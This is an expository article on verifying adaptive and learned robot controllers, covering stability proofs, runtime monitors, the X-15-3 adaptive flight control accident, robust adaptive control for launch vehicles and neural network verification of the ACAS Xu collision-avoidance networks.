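# Predicting and Verifying Robots That Adapt: Learned Controllers and Reconfigurable Bodies

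## Adaptive controllers, changeable bodies and what it means to verify them

An adaptive robot is one whose behaviour changes while it is in service, because its controller retunes itself or keeps learning, or because its body changes through damage, loading or reassembly. Verifying a robot means proving that a stated property, such as never hitting a person, holds for every behaviour that a model of the robot allows. Adaptation makes this difficult because the proof applies to the robot as its engineers modelled it before delivery, and a month later the robot may no longer match that model. Research on the problem comes from machine learning, from control theory, where engineers have studied self-adjusting controllers since the 1950s, and from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs and machines.

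### Controller, body and loop

A cart rolling towards a wall illustrates most of the difficulty. It is moving at 4 m/s when its brakes come on 10 m from the wall, and they slow it at 1 to 2 m/s², depending on the floor and the wear of the pads. A cart that brakes steadily at a rate b from a speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, which is 8 m at the weakest rate and 4 m at the strongest. However the braking varies within that range, the cart stops at least 2 m short of the wall, so this calculation is a small proof of safety.

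The cart's state consists of its distance to the wall and its speed. The dynamics are the rule for how the state changes from one moment to the next, given the brake command. A controller, which machine-learning researchers call a policy, turns sensor readings into that command. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) write this as sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) + ηₜ, where s is the state, a is the action (here, the brake command), f is the dynamics and η is a disturbance that nobody controls. When the action depends on the state, the controller and body form a closed loop.

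Verifying a controller is different from verifying the loop it runs in. Tran and Xiang (2020), in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems*, point out that a specification for a neural network on its own usually concerns the network's outputs, while one for a control system concerns the state of the machine. For example, "The controller commands full braking at every distance under 10 m" is a statement about the cart's controller, and "The cart never touches the wall" is a statement about the loop. The first stays true however many crates are loaded onto the cart, but the added weight can easily make the second false.

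### Four ways to adapt

The oldest way to adapt a controller is to retune its gains, the multipliers that set, for example, how much torque a motor applies per degree of error. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) quotes a 1957 definition of an adaptive controller as one that monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Vernade and colleagues simulate a joint that has to follow a target angle. The command is a weighted sum of the target, the actual angle and the actual speed, with the three gains as weights. Partway through the run, the joint's damping coefficient drops from 10 to 0.1, so the sluggish joint suddenly swings almost freely. At every step, an update rule compares the joint's motion with that of an ideal joint and adjusts the gains to reduce the difference. When the damping drops, the gains jump and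 the joint keeps following its target.

Learned controllers usually adapt in another way, which depends on how engineers train them. The policy is a neural network, a large formula whose output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly lets the policy act, scores the outcome with a reward, and shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The very large number of attempts would break a real robot, so engineers train the policy in simulation, where one program can run thousands of robots at once. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) cites a four-legged robot whose policy took under four minutes to train for flat ground.

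No simulator is exact. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) list links that bend, parts that wear and batteries whose voltage sags under load, reducing the torque the motors can deliver. They also warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's errors. The common remedy is domain randomisation, in which the training program draws mass, friction and similar parameters at random so that the policy has to cope with a range of robots. Engineers still choose the ranges largely by trial and experience, according to He and Xu, who also note a legged robot for which randomisation was not enough until engineers had also improved the motor model.

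A policy trained over such a range can also infer which robot it is driving. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) gives the policy the robot's state and eight numbers that encode hidden conditions such as payload, friction and motor strength. The simulator can supply these numbers because the true conditions are known in simulation. On the real robot, a second network estimates them from the last half second of states and commands, since a loaded leg responds differently to the same command than an unloaded one. The estimate updates ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second. The weights stay fixed after training, but the robot's response to a given situation depends on what has just happened to it. Training covered payloads from 0 to 6 kg on a robot of about 12 kg. The estimate can be wrong, so *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (Kumar, Li and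 colleagues, 2022) retrained the policy on imperfect estimates, because a policy trained only on exact values may perform poorly with imperfect ones.

Some robots do update their weights after leaving the simulator. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes a system in which a small learned network corrects the actions of a larger, slower one. Across four real tasks with 30 trials each, successes rose from 50 to 116 out of 120 after at most ten minutes of learning on the robot per task. People still had to reset the scene between attempts, and engineers had to write a reward for each task.

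Finally, the body can change. He and Xu use the term embodiment gap for a difference in body, sensors or action interface between the robot that supplied the training and the robot that has to use it. Losing a leg or adding a module creates such a gap. A payload is the mildest case, but it can still make the cart crash. Suppose a load of crates raises the cart's mass by a third. The braking force is unchanged, so the minimum deceleration falls to 0.75 m/s². The cart now needs 10.7 m to stop but has only 10 m, so it hits the wall at 1 m/s. The earlier proof is still valid, but its premise that the brakes slow the cart by at least 1 m/s² is now false, even though the software hasn't changed.

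### Safety properties, reachable sets and Lyapunov functions

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. For the cart, the distance to the wall must never fall to zero. Checking this moment by moment is not enough. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the constraint set, the states that break no rule at present, from the safe set, the states from which the system can keep obeying the rule forever. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set, but it is outside the safe set because it cannot stop in time. For the unloaded cart, the safe set is every state in which the distance exceeds v²/2, since the weakest braking rate is 1. With the crates on, the boundary moves out to v²/1.5. The safe set is therefore a property of the loop, and it shrinks when the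 body gets worse at stopping.

One way to establish a safety property is to compute a reachable set, all the states the system could be in at a given time. Two seconds after braking starts, for example, the unloaded cart has travelled between 4 and 6 m and is moving at between 0 and 2 m/s. If an analyst computes these sets up to the time when the cart must have stopped, and none of them includes a collision with the wall, the property holds. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) explains that the computation can also run backwards from the collision to find the states from which the robot is not guaranteed to avoid it.

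A Lyapunov function avoids computing the motion at all. It is an energy-like quantity that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system moves. For the cart's speed, v² will do: braking makes it fall until the cart stands still. The loaded cart's v² also falls, only more slowly, so this argument survives the crates. Unfortunately it establishes only that the cart comes to rest, and the safety property is about where. (Control barrier functions, a related tool, mark off a region that the system must not leave.)

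Lyapunov functions are useful for adaptive robots because they can show that a controller is stable while it is still changing. The first widely used rule for adjusting gains, published in 1958, changed them in the direction that reduced the error fastest. Annaswamy and Fradkov recount that this rule could make the system unstable, particularly when the adjustment lagged behind the measurement, and that from the mid-1960s engineers began deriving their rules from Lyapunov functions instead. Vernade and colleagues use a function whose one-variable form is U = Pe² + Θ²/Γ, where e is the gap between the robot's motion and the ideal motion, Θ is the gap between the present gains and the ideal gains, and P and Γ are positive constants. The designer picks an update rule under which U cannot rise. The error then shrinks toward zero even if the gains never reach their ideal values, which the designer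 does not need to know.

So adaptation does not rule out proof, but the proof assumes that ideal gains exist, meaning that a perfectly tuned controller could cancel the change in the robot. This holds for a joint that loses its damping but not for one that seizes. The argument is also simplest in continuous time, and applying it to a digital controller typically requires small adjustments or extra safeguards. Even then, researchers in the 1980s found that rules of this type could fail under bounded disturbances or when the model left out some of the robot's dynamics, and much of the later theory corrects these failures.

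### Four kinds of assurance

Analysts can use reachable sets or Lyapunov functions to prove that a property holds in every case allowed by the dynamics and disturbance limits they assume in a model. Testing can't provide that guarantee, but the proof can take a lot of computation. Verifying even simple properties of a neural network on its own is hard in the worst case, and *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021) describes a further problem when the network is part of a control loop. The analysis puts slightly loose bounds on the network's outputs, which influence its next inputs, so the looseness compounds with every step until the bounds may be too wide to prove anything. Manganaris and colleagues find that methods that propagate sets through the network and dynamics have mostly succeeded on small simulated problems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars.

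A statistical bound needs no model of the dynamics. Suppose the cart makes 20 runs and always stops in time. If its true failure probability were p, the probability of 20 clean runs would be (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 13.9%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the cart fails in fewer than 13.9% of runs. Fifty clean runs lower the bound to 5.8%, and about 300 lower it to 1%. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation works with probabilities of one in a billion for the most serious failures. By the same arithmetic, testing alone would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure.

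These figures assume that the runs are independent and that future runs resemble them. Twenty clean runs without crates are no evidence that the cart will succeed when loaded, and at its weakest braking the loaded cart fails every time. In the benchmark study *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), learned policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of attempts under normal conditions, but average success dropped to between 33.9% and 71.2% when the testers changed the conditions before a run. Success under normal conditions did not reliably predict success under changed ones. When conditions changed during a run, a policy with 97.8% normal success did worse than one with 93.3%.

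Failure search, or falsification, looks for a single case that breaks the property. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, describes the usual form, in which the system runs in a simulator as a black box while an algorithm looks for disturbances that make it fail. The search requires a simulator and a range of disturbances to try. Any failure it finds is definite, at least in the simulator, and engineers can study it. Finding no failure doesn't prove that the property holds. For the cart, any braking rate below 0.8 m/s² causes a crash, so a search between 0.5 and 2 would find a crash almost at once, but a search between 1 and 2 could run for years without finding one.

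Runtime enforcement guards the main controller during operation instead of proving it safe beforehand. A monitor watches the state and hands control to a simple, trusted backup controller when the state is about to leave the safe set. The cart's monitor would trigger full braking once the distance had shrunk to v²/2, which is 8 m at 4 m/s. This works regardless of what the main controller is or how it chooses its commands. Hobbs and colleagues consider it a chief advantage that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes, which makes the approach very attractive for a controller that keeps learning.

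The monitor does not protect against changes to the body. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees no longer hold when the real system differs significantly from its model, and the monitor's figure of 8 m comes from such a model. If the loaded cart's main controller leaves the braking to the backup, the cart hits the wall at 2 m/s, twice its impact speed when braking began at 10 m.

### Covering change in advance

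An engineer who knows about the crates can widen the model. If the proof assumes braking of only 0.75 m/s², the cart is safe again, provided it brakes at 10.7 m or keeps its speed below about 3.8 m/s. But every cart then brakes early, loaded or not, and a load that halved the braking rate again would require more than 21 m. The range of conditions the model covers has to end somewhere, and it is hard to say where for a robot that can lose a limb or gain a module.

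Letting the cart estimate its own braking, and brake early only when it is heavy, removes the waste, but someone then has to show how wrong the estimate can be and how late it can arrive. At 4 m/s, the cart would travel up to 2 m while collecting a half-second history like the one in RMA, so when loaded it would have to start testing its brakes almost 13 m from the wall. The state also grows. The cart's state had two numbers, while RMA's estimator reads 2,100, made up of 30 state values and 12 commands from each of fifty past steps. A proof about the control loop has to account for every history those numbers could form.

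If the weights change, neither a proof nor a statistical bound for the old network carries over to the new one. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) examines the statistical case for conformal prediction, which turns past prediction errors into error bounds. A bound calibrated under one policy does not directly apply to the next, because the new policy steers the robot into different situations. The paper adds a margin for how far the update can shift the robot's motion. This requires a limit on that shift, and without one the testing has to start again. In the example from *Physical AI*, the robot learned each task in at most ten minutes, but showing afterwards, by trials alone, that it fails less than 1% of the time would take about 300 runs per task without a failure.

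## The X-15-3 accident: an adaptive flight controller without a stability proof

Between December 1961 and November 1967, one of the three X-15 rocket planes made 65 flights with a controller that adjusted its own gains. Nobody had proved that the aircraft would stay stable while the gains changed. On the 65th flight it broke up in the air, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only accident up to then that had killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

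### Gains at the edge of oscillation

An X-15 flight lasted about 12 minutes. A B-52 bomber released the aircraft at about 14 km, its rocket engine carried it higher, and it glided back to land. The highest flight reached 108 km. Its tail surfaces steered it by deflecting air, so the effect of each degree of movement grew with the dynamic pressure, ρv²/2, where ρ is the air density and v is the aircraft's speed. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that dynamic pressure ranged from almost zero to about 90 kilopascals, close to atmospheric pressure at sea level. A gain that suits thin air is far too high in thick air, where the same command turns the aircraft much harder.

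Storing a gain for each combination of speed and altitude would have required reliable air measurements and a good knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. The MH-96, a controller built by Minneapolis Honeywell, needed neither. The pilot's stick commanded a rate of rotation. The MH-96 compared the aircraft's actual rate with that of an idealised aircraft, which followed the stick with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. It multiplied the difference by the gain and used the result to move the control surfaces.

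A control loop with delays starts to oscillate if its gain is high enough, because each correction arrives late and overshoots. The MH-96 used the start of this oscillation to find the highest usable gain. Thompson and Welsh explain how in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*. A band-pass filter let through only signals near the frequency at which the actuator loop would begin to oscillate. A circuit converted the filtered signal into a steady voltage proportional to the size of the oscillation and compared it with a fixed reference. Motors raised the gain when the voltage was below the reference and lowered it when the voltage was above. The gain therefore rose as the air thinned and fell as it thickened, in theory staying close to the value at which the loop becomes unstable.

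For most of the programme this worked well. In 65 flights, only two lasting failures affected the system's performance, and the pilot noticed just one. Engineers once coated one tail surface with heat-shielding material until it was 2.5 cm thicker than the other, with no effect on handling. In the simulator, the MH-96 kept the aircraft flyable even after engineers had changed the aircraft's aerodynamics so much that no pilot could control it unaided. Pilots rated the system about the same as the fixed-gain X-15s in dense air, but preferred it above the atmosphere and during re-entry, when its higher gain damped out oscillations before the air thickened.

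However, the gain was seldom at its critical value. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements contain some signal at the filter's frequency, and any of them could lower the gain. Pilots usually didn't notice, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling.

Too high a gain was more dangerous. A large, slow command could push the electronics to their voltage limits, so that the small, fast oscillation no longer reached the filter. The gain changer then detected no oscillation and raised the gain. The loop became unstable, and the oscillation grew until the actuators were moving as fast as they could. It then became self-sustaining, which engineers call a limit cycle. According to NASA, this briefly made the aircraft uncontrollable in roll on two flights. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

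### The flight of 15 November 1967

Adams was to climb to about 76 km and run several experiments on the way. One of them used a moving probe in a wingtip pod to measure the shock wave ahead of it. The probe had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, but its commercial motor contained a high-voltage component that arced in thin air, according to a feature by NASA's Engineering and Safety Center.

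*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) puts the start of the arcing one minute after release, at about 27 km. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on, and Adams reported them. The electrical noise also reached the MH-96 and repeatedly lowered its gains.

According to Thompson and Welsh, the low gains would have mattered little in dense air. Near the top of the climb, though, the tail surfaces had almost no air to act on, and the aircraft turned by firing small rocket jets. The MH-96 armed the jets when the average gain rose to the 90% level and disarmed them when it fell to 60%, since a high gain normally meant thin air. Noise held the gains down, so the jets stayed off most of the time the aircraft was above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed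 this. By bad luck, the jets had just rearmed each time Adams was due to manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded when he tried.

During a planned rocking of the wings, the aircraft had started to drift slowly to the right. Shortly after the aircraft peaked at about 80 km, Adams switched to a left-hand stick that fired the jets directly. He had earlier changed the main attitude display to a rarely used mode, but he apparently read it as if it were in the normal one, and so turned the aircraft further off course. Ground control told him he was a little high but in good shape. Fourteen seconds later he reported that the controls felt "squirrelly", and 22 seconds after that he reported that he was in a spin. The aircraft had turned sideways to its path while falling at about five times the speed of sound.

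The aircraft came out of the spin after about half a minute, upside down and diving, at about 37 km. The large commands and fast rotation during the spin had masked the signals that normally lowered the gains, and all the gains had risen to their maximum. The pitch gain should have fallen as the aircraft entered thicker air, but it stayed high. Seven seconds after the spin ended, the pitch loop went into a limit cycle. The tail surfaces swung through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, completing a cycle about every 1.5 seconds, and Adams no longer had effective control in pitch or roll. He could have lowered the gain by hand but did not. Thompson and Welsh suggest several possible reasons, including the lack of any warning and the violence of the motion. The aircraft began to break up after 17 seconds in the limit cycle.

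### What the adaptive system contributed

Thompson and Welsh held the adaptive system only partly responsible, because faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the limit cycle. They still gave it some of the blame because in theory it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises.

Four decades after the accident, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the flight in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*. They modeled the electrical disturbance as a sudden loss of 80% of the right tail surface's effectiveness, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left the planned path near its peak and went into a spin, and the gain changer entered a limit cycle. Unlike in the real flight, the wings did not rock excessively and the aircraft never recovered from the spin.

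They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that adds an adaptive correction to a conventional controller. The conventional controller's gains are computed for ten points along the flight, and the correction's update rule has a stability proof. The rule accounts for how far the surfaces can move and keeps the adjustable parameters within preset bounds. After the same 80% loss, which cut the right surface's usable range from 30 degrees each way to 6, the simulated aircraft completed its flight. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller.

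That is much more than the simulation can support. The simulation tested the new design on a control surface that lost effectiveness, a failure its equations already had a term for. Neither Thompson and Welsh nor Barshi and colleagues report such a loss. Dydek and colleagues wrote that no recorded data from the flight were available and relied on the radio transcript, although Thompson and Welsh had already published a record of its pitch gain, attitude and actuator position. The thesis behind the simulation, Dydek's *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (2007), models the gain changer's filter as a linear formula with no voltage limits. The simulated limit cycle therefore cannot have started the way NASA describes for the earlier incidents, in which saturated electronics masked the oscillation.

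*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces how faults in the electrical power, flight control and instruments affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. Jeb Orr, the review's technical lead, analyzed the limit cycle using describing functions. This classical method replaces a nonlinear component, such as an actuator at its speed limit, with an approximate gain that depends on the size of the oscillation, so an engineer can calculate when an oscillation will sustain itself. Orr told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might not have found this case.

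Orr's group concludes that the adaptive system played a direct part in the break-up. Barshi and colleagues write that loads from the limit cycle destroyed the aircraft, and they list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. But they judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off at the first clear signs of malfunction. They add that the limit cycle probably would not have happened if Adams had disengaged the MH-96, as he was supposed to, when he switched to the left-hand stick.

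The two groups agree that the electrical disturbance came first and that the MH-96 ended in a limit cycle that prevented recovery. They disagree about what caused the spin. Dydek and colleagues attribute the drift and the spin to a control loop with a damaged actuator, which a better adaptive law could have handled. In the account by Orr's group, the jets were working intermittently and the pilot was misreading a display, and a stability proof for the tail surfaces would have changed neither. A better law might still have prevented the limit cycle after the spin, but the simulation did not test this because the simulated MH-96 never got out of the spin.

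The proof also addresses a different limit from the one the X-15-3 reached. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek and colleagues describe their design as accommodating magnitude saturation, a limit on how far a control surface can move. In the final dive, the surfaces were moving as fast as they could. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) later extended the guarantee to hard limits on both distance and speed.

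### A stability proof and how it fails

A much simpler system shows what such a proof involves. Let x be an unwanted rotation and x′ its rate of change, with

x′ = ax + u,

where u is the control and a is an unknown constant. If a is positive, the rotation grows when left alone. The control u = −kx stops it as long as k is greater than a, but the designer doesn't know a. An adaptive controller can instead raise the gain for as long as any rotation remains, using the rule k′ = gx² with a positive constant g.

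To prove that this works, take the Lyapunov function

V = x²/2 + (k − a − 1)²/(2g).

The rate of change of V is xx′ + (k − a − 1)k′/g. Substituting the equations for x′ and k′ gives (a − k)x² + (k − a − 1)x², which is −x². V therefore never rises, so neither x nor k can grow without limit. Because V also cannot fall below zero, the total of x² over time is finite, and x approaches zero. The proof uses a + 1 as the ideal gain. If a = 1, g = 1, and the system starts at x = 1 and k = 0, the rotation first grows to about 1.41, then approaches zero as k settles at about 2.41.

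The proof assumes that u acts at once. Suppose instead that the command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, perhaps an amplifier and a hydraulic actuator, which the designer left out of the model. For a fixed k and a = 1, the loop's characteristic equation becomes

0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0.

The loop is stable if every solution s has a negative real part. The standard test for a cubic requires k > 1 and 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(k − 1), so k must be between 1 and 16.2. At the upper limit, the loop oscillates about 1.4 times a second.

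A gain of 2.41 is well inside this range, but nothing keeps it there. The rule can only raise k, and it responds to noise in the same way as to real rotation. If noise keeps the measured x at a root-mean-square value of 0.1, k climbs by 0.01 every second and passes the limit of 16.2 after about 23 minutes. The oscillation then grows and raises k faster, which in turn speeds up the oscillation's growth. A large disturbance can push k past the limit much sooner. In the ideal loop, starting at x = 16 raises k to about 17, which is harmless there but unstable with the lags. Unlike this rule, the MH-96 had a way to lower its gain, although that mechanism did not work in the final dive.

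In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), Rohrs, Valavani and two colleagues at MIT showed that this weakness affected a wide class of adaptive controllers that researchers had already proved stable. They found two "infinite-gain operators" in the error equations, meaning that a bounded input could produce an unbounded response. Sinusoidal commands at particular frequencies, or disturbances in the measured output, could raise the loop gain until it excited fast dynamics that the model had left out. Every physical system has such dynamics. When a journal published the paper in 1985, the journal's editor noted that it had already caused years of discussion and added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

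### Dead zones, projection and leakage

The remedies that followed all restrict the adaptation. With a dead zone, the controller stops adjusting k when the error is small enough to be noise. If k changes only while the magnitude of x exceeds 0.3, noise at 0.1 will rarely change it. The designer has to know roughly how large the noise is, and the controller no longer drives an error inside the zone all the way to zero.

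Projection keeps the parameters inside a fixed range. Capping k at 10 would keep the example stable, but only because 10 is high enough to control the rotation and too low to destabilise the actuators. Choosing the cap therefore requires some knowledge of both a and the neglected lags.

Leakage makes the gain decay when nothing is pushing it up. The rule becomes k′ = gx² − σk, with a small positive σ, so steady noise can hold k at a certain level but cannot raise it forever. The gain also decays when it is doing useful work. With g = 1, a = 1 and σ = 0.01, even the ideal loop without lags or noise settles at k = 1 and x = 0.1 instead of removing the rotation completely. (The redesign by Dydek and colleagues includes a decay term that switches on once the parameters reach their preset size.)

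According to a 2021 timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society, guaranteed robustness margins came decades after these modifications. Engineers who certify aircraft want to know the gain margin, the factor by which a loop's gain could rise before the loop became unstable. For the example with k fixed at 2.41, the gain margin is 16.2 divided by 2.41, or about 6.7. While k is changing, no single gain margin describes the loop. *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, an MIT thesis, describes practically useful margins for adaptive systems as a problem still open after the theory of the early 1980s.

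In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used projection to obtain a robustness result for linear systems whose states can all be measured. When a parameter is at the edge of its permitted range, it stops changing, and the methods for linear systems apply again. Dydek instead estimated margins by increasing the uncertainty in a simulation until it failed. The proof for a linear aircraft model covered any partial loss of a control surface's effectiveness, but the full nonlinear simulation became unstable when the loss was severe enough.

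### Bounded adaptation on the Space Launch System

Orr also helped design an adaptive controller for NASA's Space Launch System, a heavy rocket for crewed flights. In *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, Orr and VanZwieten complain that much adaptive theory ignores bending structures and sloshing propellant, and that engineers struggle to relate its results to gain margins. Their design descends from the MH-96 but uses adaptation much more sparingly. A conventional controller flies the rocket, and the adaptive part only multiplies that controller's output by a factor kT, which is normally 1.

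This factor is the sum of a fixed minimum k₀ and an adaptive gain kₐ, which changes according to

kₐ′ = p(1 − kₐ/kmax)e² − αkₐy − β(kT − 1),

where p, α and β are positive constants. The first term raises the gain when the rocket departs from its intended motion, measured by e, and shrinks to nothing as kₐ approaches its limit kmax. In the second, y measures fast oscillation in the controller's own output, so the gain falls when the loop starts to shake. This is the principle of the MH-96, but a digital filter does the measuring and does not saturate as the analogue electronics did. The last term is a form of leakage that brings kT back to 1 when neither error nor oscillation is present. In an example by Orr and VanZwieten, a conventional controller with a gain margin of 2 gets a k₀ of 0.5 and a kmax of 1.5, so the adaptive part can at most halve or double its gain.

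These limits do not prove stability. Orr and VanZwieten allow designers to set kmax slightly above the value at which the normal rocket would become unstable, because a rocket that has lost some of its control power may need the extra gain. If the rocket is undamaged, its stability then depends on the oscillation term reducing the gain in time. In 2013 NASA tried the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories in normal and extreme conditions. Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues describe in *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode* how the adaptive component also brought an unstable vibration of the aircraft's structure under control.

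## ACAS Xu: proving properties of a learned collision-avoidance controller

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes near, it advises whether to turn, in which direction and how hard. Its decisions originally came from a large table, and researchers trained neural networks to imitate the table to save memory. The networks have since become a standard test case for proving properties of learned controllers. Their weights stay fixed after training, so unlike the X-15's gain changer, they do not adjust themselves in flight. This makes them easier to verify than a controller that keeps learning. Even so, the first proofs did not address whether the aircraft collide, which is the most important question.

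### A table and 45 networks

Engineers computed the table in advance by modelling an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Seven numbers describe each state: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. For every state on a grid, the table lists the expected penalty for each of five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest penalty. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and weak or strong turns to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

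According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table needs over 2 GB of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks that replace it, one for each combination of nine values of the time and five previous advisories, need less than 3 MB in total. Each network takes the other five numbers as inputs, passes them through six hidden layers of 50 units, and outputs a score for each advisory.

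Compressing the table into neural networks changes some of its advisories. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the table. The networks agreed with the table in 92% to 99% of the states where it advises "clear of conflict", but in only 57% to 70% of the states where it advises a turn. Because "clear of conflict" fills most of the table, an average over all states would hide the lower agreement on turns.

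### Splitting and bounding

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies the function relu(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with 0. A verifier searches for an input that breaks the property, and showing that no such input exists proves the property. If the sign of every unit's sum were fixed, the network would reduce to a linear formula, and linear programming could settle the question. The verifier can assume a sign for a unit and try the other if the first yields no violation. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so it has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

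The verifier uses the permitted range of the inputs to compute bounds on each unit's sum. If the range between those bounds is entirely positive or entirely negative, the unit needs no split. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number with an interval and computes new intervals through the network one operation at a time. It is fast, but the intervals can be much too wide.

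Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units that both compute relu(x), and an output that subtracts one unit from the other. The output is always 0. Interval arithmetic bounds each unit between 0 and 1, so it bounds the output between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent, although both depend on the same x.

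Cutting the input range into pieces tightens the bound slowly. The bound is exact between −1 and 0, where both units are 0, but between 0 and 1 the intervals still give [−1, 1]. Narrowing this to [−0.01, 0.01] takes 100 pieces of width 0.01. Cutting each of the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network into 100 pieces would produce ten billion boxes.

Better methods bound each unit with formulas in x instead of plain numbers. For x between −1 and 1, relu(x) lies between x/2 and (x + 1)/2. The difference between the two units is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and the bound shrinks to [−1/2, 1/2] without splitting the input range. Splitting the range at x = 0 then shows that the difference is exactly 0, because both units equal 0 on one side and x on the other. Most leading verifiers likewise compute bounds, split a unit or input range that is still undecided, and compute the bounds again.

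### What Reluplex proved about single networks

Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, avoids splits in a different way. It treats the input and output of each relu as two separate variables. The simplex algorithm, a method for linear programming, first finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, even if some pairs still violate the relu rule. Reluplex then repairs those pairs one at a time and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. It also tightens the bounds as it goes. Often, splitting about a tenth of the units was enough to settle all the others.

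Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. Two forbid "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, taking about 8 hours for one property and 3.5 hours for the other. Another property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, at an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. It proved four more properties for one network each.

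Reluplex also found failures. When the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network should either repeat that advisory or output "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and the network's output there differed from the table's. The team intended to retrain the network, which would then need new proofs.

Choosing which properties to prove is a separate problem. One property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which Reluplex reached an answer, and the team then judged the behaviour acceptable. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same ten properties on the tables themselves. Six hold wherever they apply, including the one that failed on 35 networks. The other four each fail in at least one table. For example, one property requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. Reluplex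 had proved this for one network, but it fails in the two tables used after a right turn. If the tables are the reference, a network that satisfied this property everywhere would be wrong.

Reluplex's run times are now out of date. The annual competition for neural network verification tools allows 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 13 tools took part that year. The winner, α,β-CROWN, handles convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks as well as simple layered ones. Two researchers produced the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The largest network in the competition is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 in an ACAS Xu network.

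Those sizes are a poor guide to controllers, because a controller has to be right over its whole operating range, whereas a typical question about an image classifier concerns tiny changes to one image. In 2017, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that one ACAS Xu advisory stayed the same when the scaled inputs changed by up to 0.01, and four hours when they changed by up to 0.1. The 2026 benchmarks on the stability or safety of control loops use networks with 275 to about 4,000 parameters.

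The competition's new specification format may matter more for controllers that change than the size of the networks does. The format can describe several networks in one query, so an engineer could ask whether a retrained network ever behaves differently from the previous one.

### Working backwards from a collision

A network can satisfy all of these properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision. The properties are open-loop, meaning that they concern a single run of the network, not the closed loop it forms with the aircraft. For example, a property that only forbids "clear of conflict" allows a turn in either direction, even if only one avoids the intruder.

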